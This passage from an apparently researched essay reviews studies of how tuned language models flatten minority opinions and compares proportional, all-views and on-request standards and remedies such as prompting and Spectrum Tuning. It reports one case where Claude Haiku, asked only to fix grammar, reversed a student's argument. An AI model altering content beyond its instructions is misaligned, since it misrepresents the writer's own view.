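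Decoding is a less convincing explanation when the models' answers show a link that barely exists among people. In the answers from four of the models, specialists in the philosophy of biology were on average 43 percentage points more likely to hold that personal identity is biological. The full survey of 1,785 philosophers found no significant difference. The models seem to have matched the word "biology" in the specialism to the word "biological" in the answer.

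Naming a group can bring out a minority view when the group really does hold it, as happened in one case. About 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, compared with about 17% of other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 also linked this specialism strongly to theism.

Shi and Haupt also preference-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 real answers from an earlier survey, treating each philosopher's own answer as preferred and the opposite stance as rejected. Tuning made the overall pattern of correlations between questions more realistic, but it reduced the entropy of the answers by about 9%. On 15 questions, the tuned model gave the same answer for every philosopher. Training on the answers of people who disagree therefore doesn't guarantee varied output.

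### Where simulation has worked

Other researchers have had more success. According to Shi and Haupt, Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 reproduced Americans' political opinions and the links between those opinions. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer surveys as each of them. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as those people did when they answered again.

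These results are consistent with the flattening. Wang and colleagues point out that successful replications have mostly compared population averages or multiple-choice answers, while their own study compared the range of open-ended answers within a group. An interview also gives the model a person's actual opinions, which a group label doesn't, so the model can repeat an unusual opinion without having learned how common it is. The interview study therefore shows that a model can preserve individual differences when the prompt contains them, but researchers have to collect them from people first.

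### Rewriting a finished text

Editing should be easier still, because the writer has already supplied the view and the words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) tested how much of the writer remains after GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rephrase or correct people's texts. For stories and research abstracts from before ChatGPT, the variance in writing complexity fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by a fifth to a half.

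The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the writers' traits from the original texts and applied them to the rewritten versions. The scores below combine precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |

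Rewriting removed about 85% of the classifiers' advantage over chance in predicting the author's age, but only 36% for gender and 42% for party. The classifiers were also more likely to attribute the rewritten texts than the originals to older people, men and Democrats, whoever had written them. Some of the decline may reflect the unfamiliar style of the rewritten texts, since the classifiers were trained only on originals. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might detect signs of the author that these missed.

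Writing can lose such signs and still keep its viewpoint. For example, a Republican's argument can survive in prose that a classifier attributes to a Democrat. Sourati and colleagues note that losing these signs can also protect writers from surveillance or discrimination.

Newer models still push writers towards a common style. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three models shifted all 13 measured features of style in the same direction. Contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, for example, and words became longer. Vocabulary within each story also became more varied, even as the stories grew more alike. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but did not reverse them. The rewrites also used fewer words that mark causes and more abstract language,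 so readers saw less of the narrators' own reasoning.

### When editing changes the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied the positions people took in their writing as well as their style. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

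When more text is neutral, every view has a smaller share, as in the tuned models' political answers. If editing made a fifth of the essays for each position on the voting age neutral, a 70/25/5 split would become 56/20/4, with the remaining 20% neutral.

The second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of self-selection. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, along with experts' comments and the students' own revisions. Three models then revised the same drafts using the same comments. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and mostly in one shared direction.

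A model asked to correct only the grammar could still alter the argument. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's version reversed the comparison: the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion but added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

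### Suggestions while writing

A model's suggestions can influence a text before the writer has finished a sentence. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Randomly selected participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

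With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and a classifier's accuracy in telling the two groups apart fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. For the emails alone, which had no Indian foods or festivals to reveal the writer's group, accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. The suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so grammar correction doesn't explain the convergence.

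The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing more than they moved American writing towards unassisted Indian writing, though both effects were small. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's Western bias. Suggested text also made up more of the Indians' essays (53%) than the Americans' (42%), which may have contributed.

The essays also lost detail. One Indian participant, writing without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. An essay written with suggestions still mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also described the festival as a time of family gatherings, "happiness and warmth".

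There is less evidence that the suggestions changed people's preferences. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet 12.5% of Indians wrote about Christmas without suggestions and 13.9% did with them. Thirteen of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose an Indian public figure, as did 16 of the 36 who saw suggestions. That difference could easily be due to chance.

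## How much of the output minority views should get

People disagree about what a remedy should aim for. If 5% of people would abolish the voting age, a model could argue for abolition in 5% of its replies on the subject (the distributional standard), mention the view in every such reply (the Overton standard), or make the case for it when a user asks (the steerable standard).

### Views in proportion to their holders

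Proportional output is the natural target for simulating a population. A polling firm that draws 1,000 replies wants about 50 of them to express C, because it will estimate each view's share from the whole batch. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that where people's values differ, uniform output is inevitably biased towards one part of the population. That is a good reason not to answer A every time, but it doesn't favor proportional output over a reply that sets out all three views, which avoids the same bias.

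European law has something like a proportional standard for broadcasting. Abiri and Towfigh cite *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), in which the European Court of Human Rights called for "diversity of overall programme content" that reflects society's range of opinions as far as possible. The court was concerned with programming as a whole. Regular viewers will come across many opinions over time, whereas someone with a question about the voting age may ask a chatbot only once.

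Suppose a million people each ask once, and the model gives each view in proportion to how common it is. About 50,000 people get an argument for C, abolishing the limit, presented as the model's own view with no sign that few people share it. The other 950,000 get answers that don't mention C. A user would have to ask 59 times, in separate conversations, to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Proportional output also makes users less likely, on average, to hear their own view. If users split 70/25/5 among A, B and C, about 56% get a reply that agrees with them, compared with 70% when the model always answers A. Holders of B and C gain because they sometimes hear their own view instead of never hearing it, but holders of A lose more than the others gain.

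Someone also has to choose the population that the replies should represent, and no survey can settle which choice is right. Suppose one country has 90 million people who favour a policy by 80 to 20, and another has 10 million who oppose it by the same margin. The policy's supporters get 74% of the replies if every person counts equally, and 50% if every country does.

### All reasonable views in one reply

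If a reply sets out every reasonable view, a user who asks only once still sees the whole range. The former US fairness doctrine, which Abiri and Towfigh also discuss, similarly required broadcasters to present contrasting viewpoints on important public matters.

The main danger is false balance. A reply with one paragraph for each of the three views gives C a third of the space, nearly seven times its share of the population. Readers who take space as a sign of support will overestimate how many people hold C. The model could correct this by adding that about one person in twenty does, and the earlier survey experiments suggest that models are better at stating such shares than at reproducing them. But for many questions there is no survey to supply the figure.

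Someone must also decide which views to include. A rule that includes any view held by at least 5% of people could require up to 20 views in a reply, and a 1% rule could require up to 100. Either rule completely excludes a view whose support is just below the threshold.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI proposes judging answers on controversial topics by "maximum equal approval." As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Stray rejects defining neutrality as having no effect on people's beliefs, because a model trained to do that would lie to stop people changing their minds. Stray also rejects defining it as accuracy alone, because an accurate model can still deceive by choosing which true facts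 to mention.

Stray's rule protects small groups from being outvoted by requiring equal approval from the holders of each view. Suppose 70% of the population holds view A and the rest hold B or C. One draft answer satisfies 90% of A's holders but only 40% of B's and C's, while another satisfies 60% of each group. The first has more approval overall, at 75% of the population, but only the second meets Stray's rule.

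The rule also gives a hostile group a lot of power. If only 10% of the people who hold C would accept any answer that treats A fairly, the rule, applied strictly, requires an answer that only 10% of each side accepts, even if another answer would satisfy 80% of everyone else. Someone also has to decide which topics are controversial and who counts as a side.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

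False balance does the most harm on questions of fact. Suppose 30% of the public believes a false claim about a vaccine. A model that matched public opinion would assert the claim in 30% of its replies on the subject. The Overton standard could also allow the claim, because an answer with significant public support counts as reasonable. Public support is a poor test of a claim about what a vaccine does, though it is a sensible test of the view that 16-year-olds deserve a vote. A model can report that many people believe the claim, and explain why, without endorsing it.

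When the evidence is uncertain, the model should express the doubt in each reply. If one explanation is 80% likely, giving a different one to every fifth user would mislead those users without informing the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The model is supposed to reply that there are many possible causes, name the typical one and suggest when to see a doctor, rather than simply diagnose the typical cause.

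Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, classify requests by the kind of variety that would be useful.

| Kind of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The correct answer chosen |
| Random choice | A roll of a die | The option |
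| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | The creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The view |

To test whether these distinctions match people's sense of difference, the researchers had 22 people compare 105 pairs of answers. Half the participants saw the definition for the relevant kind of request, and the other half decided for themselves whether the answers were meaningfully different. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90. The participants judged only whether answers differed, so the study doesn't show that they wanted variety where the classification calls for it.

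Asking a model to vary its answers without regard to the kind of request leads to errors. When Jain and colleagues gave models general instructions to vary their answers, the models gave an average of about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. With instructions suited to the kind of request, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet gave a single answer. But the model first has to recognise the kind of request, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and the open-weight models only about 50%.

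Contested questions often mix the categories. The voting-age question includes a question of fact, whether 16-year-olds would vote in large numbers, and one mostly of values, whether they should have a say. Under the classification, the whole question would probably count as a request for an opinion, like the one about the Mother's Day gift. The classification also covers only whether the views differ, so it can't be used to decide whether C should get 5% of the replies or a third of each one.

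Even after separating facts from values, someone must decide which facts are settled. In the earlier test on disputed Wikidata claims, models often failed to acknowledge the dispute, so agreement on one factual answer doesn't prove that the answer is accurate.

### A chosen group's view on request

The steerable standard leaves much of the choice of viewpoint to the user, so no one has to work out what share of all replies each view deserves. A student preparing for a debate can ask for the best case for C, and a religious community can ask for an answer from within its own tradition.

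However, users can ask only for views they know about. Someone who has heard only of keeping or lowering the voting age has little reason to ask about abolishing it. Users who always request their own side's arguments may never see the others. The earlier experiments with identities and philosophers also showed that a model asked for a group's view may answer with a stereotype of that group.

Most users don't name a group, so a developer who adopts the steerable standard also needs a standard for the default reply.

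### What developers aim for

OpenAI's stated aims combine a neutral default with steering on request. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists two relevant rules: to assume an objective point of view, and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Both are user-level rules, which means that a user can explicitly override them.

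Proportional output would fit these aims badly, because a model that argued for C to one user in twenty would be steering that user. A reply that describes the main views without choosing between them fits much better.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including facilitating human agency, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and quotes its warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Outsiders can check rules more easily, but a model that relies on character has more room to judge whether a question is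 one of fact or of value.

OpenAI has also consulted the public, recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how models behave on value-sensitive topics. The company clarified or changed parts of the Spec where participants disagreed with it, but turned down some proposals as impractical. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and all could read English, so the group was broader than a company's staff but far from representative of the world's population.

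A company's tests for political neutrality may not check whether every view gets a fair share of the output. A press report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that the company's paper on political bias never defines "bias". The report says the tests look for three behaviours: speaking as if the model had political opinions of its own, amplifying a user's emotional language, and covering a contested topic from one side. Only the last concerns which views appear, and a reply could avoid one-sidedness by describing two views while leaving out a third.

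### Whether the law should look beyond the output

Abiri and Towfigh doubt that standards for output can solve the problem. They argue that skewed training text makes the majority's way of knowing the default and every other way a deviation, a condition they call "epistemic subordination."

They argue that three areas of law don't address this harm. Anti-discrimination law tests a particular practice, such as a diploma requirement, against a neutral baseline, but here the baseline itself is skewed and no single rule produces the result. Cultural and religious rights protect institutions that minorities run for themselves. A minority school can choose its own books, but it can't build a large model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than most minority languages have. Laws on diversity of opinion protect speakers or regulate editors, but a model has no editor who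 decides on each reply.

Abiri and Towfigh say existing rules on training data don't prevent culturally uniform models. The EU's AI Act requires sufficiently representative data for high-risk systems, but they regard this as a product-safety standard. A developer could also follow data-protection law perfectly and still produce such a model.

The best reply starts from one of the essay's own premises, that later tuning changes what a model writes but not the information stored in it. If so, the minority frameworks are still there, and a prompt or a different kind of tuning could bring them out. Some evidence supports this. On open-ended requests, including requests for opinions, Jain and colleagues got more distinct answers from all five of their models by specifying what should vary, without changing any parameters. Their judges did not check whether any real group held the views. Wang and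 colleagues likewise got more faithful answers for Black men and women by using names instead of labels. If the default can shift this easily, regulators could achieve part of the essay's aim by testing replies.

The essay's proposals also weaken its claim that training makes the majority default irreversible. One would add small models, each trained on one community's knowledge, to an existing base model. Another would redesign the alignment stage, though the essay says that alignment leaves the foundations untouched.

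Abiri and Towfigh's main example of failed correction is Gemini, which produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers after Google instructed it to generate diverse images. They conclude that the model had no framework for deciding when diversity fits the context, but the fault may have been in Google's instruction. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, general instructions to vary an answer also produced errors, and more specific instructions prevented them in the commercial models.

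The reply is weakest for communities with little text, because a prompt can't draw out views the model never learned. Abiri and Towfigh report that accuracy differs between languages, but their figures vary. Their main text gives about 70% for English and 40% for languages such as Swahili, while a footnote gives 80.7% for English and 57% for Yoruba. Either gap suggests that models are less capable in some languages, which is a different problem from knowing a minority view and treating it as secondary.

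The essay also identifies a harm that counting views would miss. A model could mention C in the right share of replies and still describe it each time as a departure from the normal rule. Stray's test might detect this, because it depends on whether people who hold C think the answer fairly includes their perspective.

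## Restoring minority views without retraining

If tuning has hidden minority views without erasing them, a different decoding rule or prompt should bring some of them back. Such changes are inexpensive, and a company can change the prompt for everyone by adding instructions that users never see. But more varied replies aren't necessarily more representative, so how often a restored view appears matters as well as whether it returns.

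### Temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature can offset sharpening, but it recovered little variety in the tests described earlier. GPT-4.1 still missed nearly half the themes in human book reviews at a temperature of 1.5. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Verine and colleagues for the stronger claim that temperature can't recover variety lost in training.

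Min-p is a decoding rule meant to make high temperatures usable. It discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. When one token dominates, the rule removes nearly everything else, and when many tokens are plausible, it keeps most of them. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 7% and removes C, while a fraction of 0.05 sets it at 3.5% and keeps C.

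Min-p can only remove options, so at a given temperature it never gives C better odds against A than plain random drawing does. Any benefit must come from the higher temperature it allows. Suppose tuning has sharpened the split to 88/11/0.5 and the program applies the temperature first. At a temperature of 1.5, a min-p fraction of 0.05 still removes C. At a temperature of 2, the same fraction keeps C, which returns to its full 5%, but a fraction of 0.1 would remove it.

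Jiang and colleagues tested the min-p decoding rule in their hivemind study. It slightly reduced the most extreme repetition but left most pairs of answers very similar. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one decoding rule is not evidence about other rules or about prompts, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that a change in training would help.

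They also doubt that min-p increases variety. An earlier reanalysis led by Schaeffer found that the inventors of min-p had omitted a third of their human ratings from the published evaluation. With all the ratings included, min-p had no advantage over ordinary decoding in quality, variety or the balance between them. According to the reanalysis, a second human evaluation by the inventors showed no advantage either.

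### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues change the request instead. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one answer according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives five jokes about coffee as an example, the first with a stated probability of 0.35 and the second with 0.25. The method can work even on a model that always gives its most likely reply, because the most likely reply to this request is a list of answers.

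Suppose a tuned model argues for position A whenever someone asks about the voting age. If asked for several positions with their probabilities, it might list A at 0.70, B at 0.25 and C at 0.05. A program that samples from this list using those probabilities gives C to about one user in twenty, which meets the distributional standard. Showing every user the whole list would come closer to the Overton standard.

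The result depends on the probabilities the model states. If it puts C at 0.20, C appears four times as often as it should. The coffee prompt also doesn't specify whether the probabilities are shares of a population, of the training text or of the model's own replies. Asking for percentages may still work, since Ahnert and colleagues got their closest match to real groups that way. But their prompts described the respondent and supplied the answer options, while Verbalized Sampling has the model generate the options. For a contested question, the prompt should at least name a population, and someone should check the numbers against a survey.

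Another version of the prompt, by Zhang and colleagues, asks for answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. If the model treats each position as one answer, this excludes both A and B, leaving only C and even rarer positions. Such a list may suit a brainstorming session but would badly misrepresent public opinion.

Verbalized Sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The main drawback is the extra text, since the model writes five answers for every one the program uses.

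Much of the gain may come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions with many answers. With up to 50 answers per question, the plain request covered 89% of the possible answers with Llama 8B and 90% with GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 79% and 69%. With up to 1,000 answers, the gaps shrank to about two percentage points. However, a plain list has no weights, so drawing from it at random would give each of the three views on the voting age a third of the replies.

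### Rewording the request

A prompt can also ask for originality without asking for a list. Schaeffer and colleagues started from the request "Write a metaphor about" a topic and tried five rewordings:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- suggesting inspiration from an unexpected domain
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
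- telling the model to consider what most language models would write, and then to take a different approach.

The wordings were chosen in advance, and the study collected 50 replies for each combination of wording, topic and model, across 12 topics and 15 models. All five wordings generally made the embeddings of the replies more varied. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the average distance between replies, pooled across all the models, from 0.34 to 0.44. Longer replies can't explain this increase, because the poet prompt's replies were about a quarter shorter than those to the original request.

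Most of the added variety was within each model. The models' average positions were no further apart by the same distance measure under four of the five rewordings, including the poet prompt. Two other measures showed a modest increase.

To check whether the replies contained new ideas or only new wording, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the core idea of each reply in samples of 100. They did this for the original request, the poet prompt and the instruction to avoid what other models would write.

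| | Original request | Poet | Avoid the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of classifiable replies | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Most common idea, share of all replies | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Equivalent number of equally common ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The most common idea appeared clearly less often, but the rise in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. The share of replies that fitted no recognised idea also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues can't tell whether these replies contain many rare ideas or random variation, and they did not test whether the quality of the replies fell.

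Their labelling was unlikely to detect a view like C. They counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 replies expressed it, and a view with a 5% share would reach that threshold in only about 3% of such samples. The experiment shows that a prompt can weaken a dominant answer, but it provides little evidence about what happens to views held by small minorities.

An instruction to avoid the usual answer also works poorly for contested questions. If a model followed it perfectly on the voting age, it would drop A, the view held by 70% of people, and split its replies between B and C, at about 83% and 17%. Asking for different opinions, as Jain and colleagues did, avoids this problem but doesn't set how often each view appears.

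*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the language in which a model reasons, and reports that mixing several languages across samples broadened the range of cultural knowledge and values in the output. This may help with views that are more common in text in other languages, though a wider range doesn't imply that each view appears in the right proportion.

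### Combining the answers of several groups

Some methods combine several models to represent a range of opinion. In *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), a large general model works with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes the system's three modes, one for each standard. The large model can summarise the community models' answers, select one answer to guide its reply, or combine the models' probabilities for the next token.

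Suppose one small model has learned the views of the city residents in the earlier example (90/8/2) and another has learned those of the country residents (50/42/8). Averaging the two gives the right overall split only if the groups are the same size. If three quarters of the population lived in the city, the true split would be 80/16.5/3.5.

The large model needs no retraining, but someone has to train the community models and find representative text for each community, which is hardest for the groups with the least text. *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges this difficulty and adds that people who belong to several communities pose a further challenge.

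Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, replace the community models with prompts. Their method estimates how a country's people would answer a survey question, without using any survey answers, in four steps:

1. A model selects the relevant traits. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. A program combines the traits into groups and estimates each group's size by multiplying published population shares. It removes impossible combinations, and a model removes implausible ones.
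3. A model invents a typical member of each group, then writes several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
4. A model reads each perspective with the survey question and gives a probability for every answer option. The program averages these within each group and then across groups.

One example asks whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, with Belgium as the country. For non-religious, university-educated men under 65, the model wrote three perspectives: too much influence, about the right amount and too little. On average, the method used about 32 groups and 88 perspectives for each question-country pair.

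Wu and colleagues tested it on GlobalOpinionQA, with 28,763 pairings across 131 countries. They measured error as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and actual splits, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Model | Direct question | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
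| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

The remaining error is large. Under the usual definition, predicting 95/5/0 when the truth is 70/25/5 gives a distance of 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the base of the logarithm. Predictions with an average error of about 0.27 could therefore miss some small minorities completely.

The method helped most in the 57% of pairings where no answer had more than 60% support. In these, Wu and colleagues found that the direct question and Modular Pluralism put too much probability on one option, while Demographic Pluralism gave more to the alternatives that people chose. In one example, where the most popular answer had only 30% support, the error was 0.169 for the direct question, 0.177 for Modular Pluralism and 0.019 for Demographic Pluralism. Where one answer had a clear majority, all the methods gave similarly concentrated predictions. The voting-age question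 is one of these cases, with 70% support for one answer, so C would probably gain less than the 30% example suggests.

Having several perspectives per group matters more than accurate group sizes. On GlobalOpinionQA, cutting each group to a single perspective did more harm than any other change tested. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population, apparently because predictions for larger groups were less accurate. The procedure has no information about how common each perspective is within a group, so it weights them equally. If a group splits 90/8/2 and each of three perspectives favours a different view, the view held by 2% gets far too much weight.

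For one model, Wu and colleagues compared predictions for individual groups with the answers of matching survey respondents. Using several perspectives instead of one reduced the error for these groups by 30%, so the gain does not come only from errors that cancel out in the national average.

The method may look more effective than it is because the researchers computed the probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which would turn a perfectly learned 70/25/5 split into more than 99.99% for A. Averaging the answers across many perspectives could then restore variety that the low temperature had removed. The effect can't always have been so extreme, since the direct question's error in the 30% example is too small for a prediction that puts nearly all the probability on one option.

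The full set took about 17 hours to run, similar to Modular Pluralism. Five perspectives per question were enough to beat Modular Pluralism in most settings, so a version that uses less compute looks feasible. However, the method outputs percentages for fixed options, not a written reply. A chatbot could use the percentages to decide which views to describe, but only if someone had first listed C among the options. Wu and colleagues also warn that the invented people may reproduce stereotypes, and that the estimates should not replace real surveys.

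### Whether prompts can recover what training removed

Karouzos and colleagues are much more pessimistic, concluding that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. Their study shows that tuning greatly reduced variety in Olmo 3, but it contains little evidence about remedies. The only change they tested on the tuned models was making the Think versions answer without reasoning first. They compared temperatures only on the base model and did not try prompts that ask for several answers.

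Turning off reasoning had mixed results. The researchers report that it recovered no variety, which is nearly true of the value-laden conversations in PRISM. But on summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the final Think model's variety score from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Some of that variety may come from bad summarising, because a judge model preferred the tuned model's summaries to reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it.

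The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Karouzos and colleagues compared a tuned model with its base model on the same request, which shows how much variety training removed. Schaeffer and colleagues compared different requests to the same tuned models, which shows that changing the request can increase variety but not how much of the lost variety it restores. If a prompt doubled the Think model's score on PRISM, as Verbalized Sampling roughly did for diversity in creative writing, the score would still be less than half the base model's. Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of predicted survey shares, which a method could improve without changing how a chatbot replies.

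Both sides can therefore be right, because training determines how often a tuned model expresses C when a user simply asks about the voting age, but a different prompt may still get it to express C if it has learned that view. Researchers could test this directly by giving the tuned Olmo 3 models a Verbalized Sampling prompt on contested questions, then comparing the positions in their replies with those of the base model and of a human sample.

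## Restoring minority views by changing the training

Changing the training takes far more resources than changing a prompt, but it can help with views that the model has barely learned. It also helps test competing explanations of why minority views are lost. If changing one stage of training restores them, that stage probably contributed to the loss, although a later stage can sometimes make up for a loss at an earlier one.

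### Giving minority text more weight in pretraining

If a view is rare in the training text because its holders write less, a developer can count their texts more than once. In the earlier example, holders of A wrote three times as many texts per person as holders of B and six times as many as holders of C, so a population split 70/25/5 produced texts split 88/11/1. Counting each text for B three times and each text for C six times restores the 70/25/5 split. This works only if the developer knows which view each text expresses and how many people hold it.

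Giving a source extra weight can also help a model that is too small to learn everything, but in tests by Gu and colleagues it helped only once the source's share of the training text passed a threshold. Just below that threshold, models needed more than 2.9 times as much training to reach 40% accuracy as the trend at higher shares predicted. Adding short rewordings of the invented biographies used in the tests worked better and did not harm the models' general abilities. For a viewpoint, the equivalent would be adding many short statements of it, which might teach a model the position but not the reasons people give for it. Gu and colleagues also warn that tests on small models are a poor guide to the right mix for large ones.

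A more radical option is to change the training objective from minimising the average penalty over all texts to minimising the penalty for the worst-served group, the one with the highest penalty. Oren and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2019, using topics as the groups.

The group that makes up 1% of writers splits 20/20/60 on the voting age, and everyone else splits about 70.5/25/4.5. If the model can't recognise the group's writing, it has to give the same split for everyone. The best split is then a mixture of the two groups' splits, with weight w on the small group's split and 1 − w on the other, where w is the weight given to the small group's texts.

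| Weight on the small group | Model's split (A/B/C) | Small group's penalty | Everyone else's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary training) | 70/25/5 | 2.15 | 0.73 |
| 9% (each text counts ten times) | 66/24.5/9.5 | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| 60% (worst-served group) | 40/22/38 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Training for the worst-served group settles where the small group's penalty equals everyone else's. The small group's penalty halves and everyone else's rises by nearly half. C then appears in 38% of the output, although only 5% of people hold it. This is partly because the small group's answers are more varied, so even a perfect model would have a higher penalty on them. Comparing only the avoidable part of each penalty gives 47/23/30, which still greatly exaggerates C.

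If the model can recognise the group, this conflict disappears, because the best answer is 20/20/60 for members and 70.5/25/4.5 for everyone else, regardless of the weights. Reweighting affects only how much capacity the model uses to learn the difference, and it makes predictions for the majority slightly worse elsewhere. The method is therefore a reasonable remedy for limited capacity but a bad one for text that gives no clue to who wrote it.

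### Instruction tuning on many answers

If tuning on one answer per request removes the alternatives, tuning on many answers should preserve them, even with the same cross-entropy loss. Olmo 3 offers some support for this. Karouzos and colleagues found that the broader data used for its Instruct version recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested the idea more directly. They collected more than 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting people's survey responses or drawing random numbers. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by several answers in random order, and the loss counts only the answers. The model must predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often people give each answer. Predicting the later answers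 teaches it to adjust to the ones it has already seen. The researchers trained for a single pass through the data, so the model had little chance to memorise individual answers.

They then compared the models' probabilities with human answers on surveys they had left out of the training. The table gives the results for GlobalOpinionQA as Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are the squares of the distances used to test Demographic Pluralism. A lower divergence means a closer match to the human answers.

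| Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

The first two columns are valuable on their own because few studies of opinions include a base model. In all three families, ordinary tuning moved the model much further from people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues attribute most of this shift to probabilities concentrated on a few options. The comparison makes the base models look better than they are, because they put only about half their probability on valid answers in these tests and the researchers rescaled that part to 100%.

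Spectrum Tuning undid this damage. In 21 comparisons across models and datasets, it did better than the base model in ten, about as well in ten and worse in one. The remaining error is still large enough to hide a small minority. For example, the earlier prediction of 95/5/0, which leaves out C, has a divergence of 0.063 or 0.091, depending on the base of the logarithm.

When Sorensen and colleagues kept the same format, loss and number of examples but replaced the varied tasks with ones that test knowledge and ability, the average divergence was 0.111 instead of 0.086. Only the data differed, so cross-entropy itself can't explain the gap. They also applied Spectrum Tuning to models that the developers had already tuned. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from base models, so ordinary tuning had evidently not destroyed what the models needed to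 give realistic shares.

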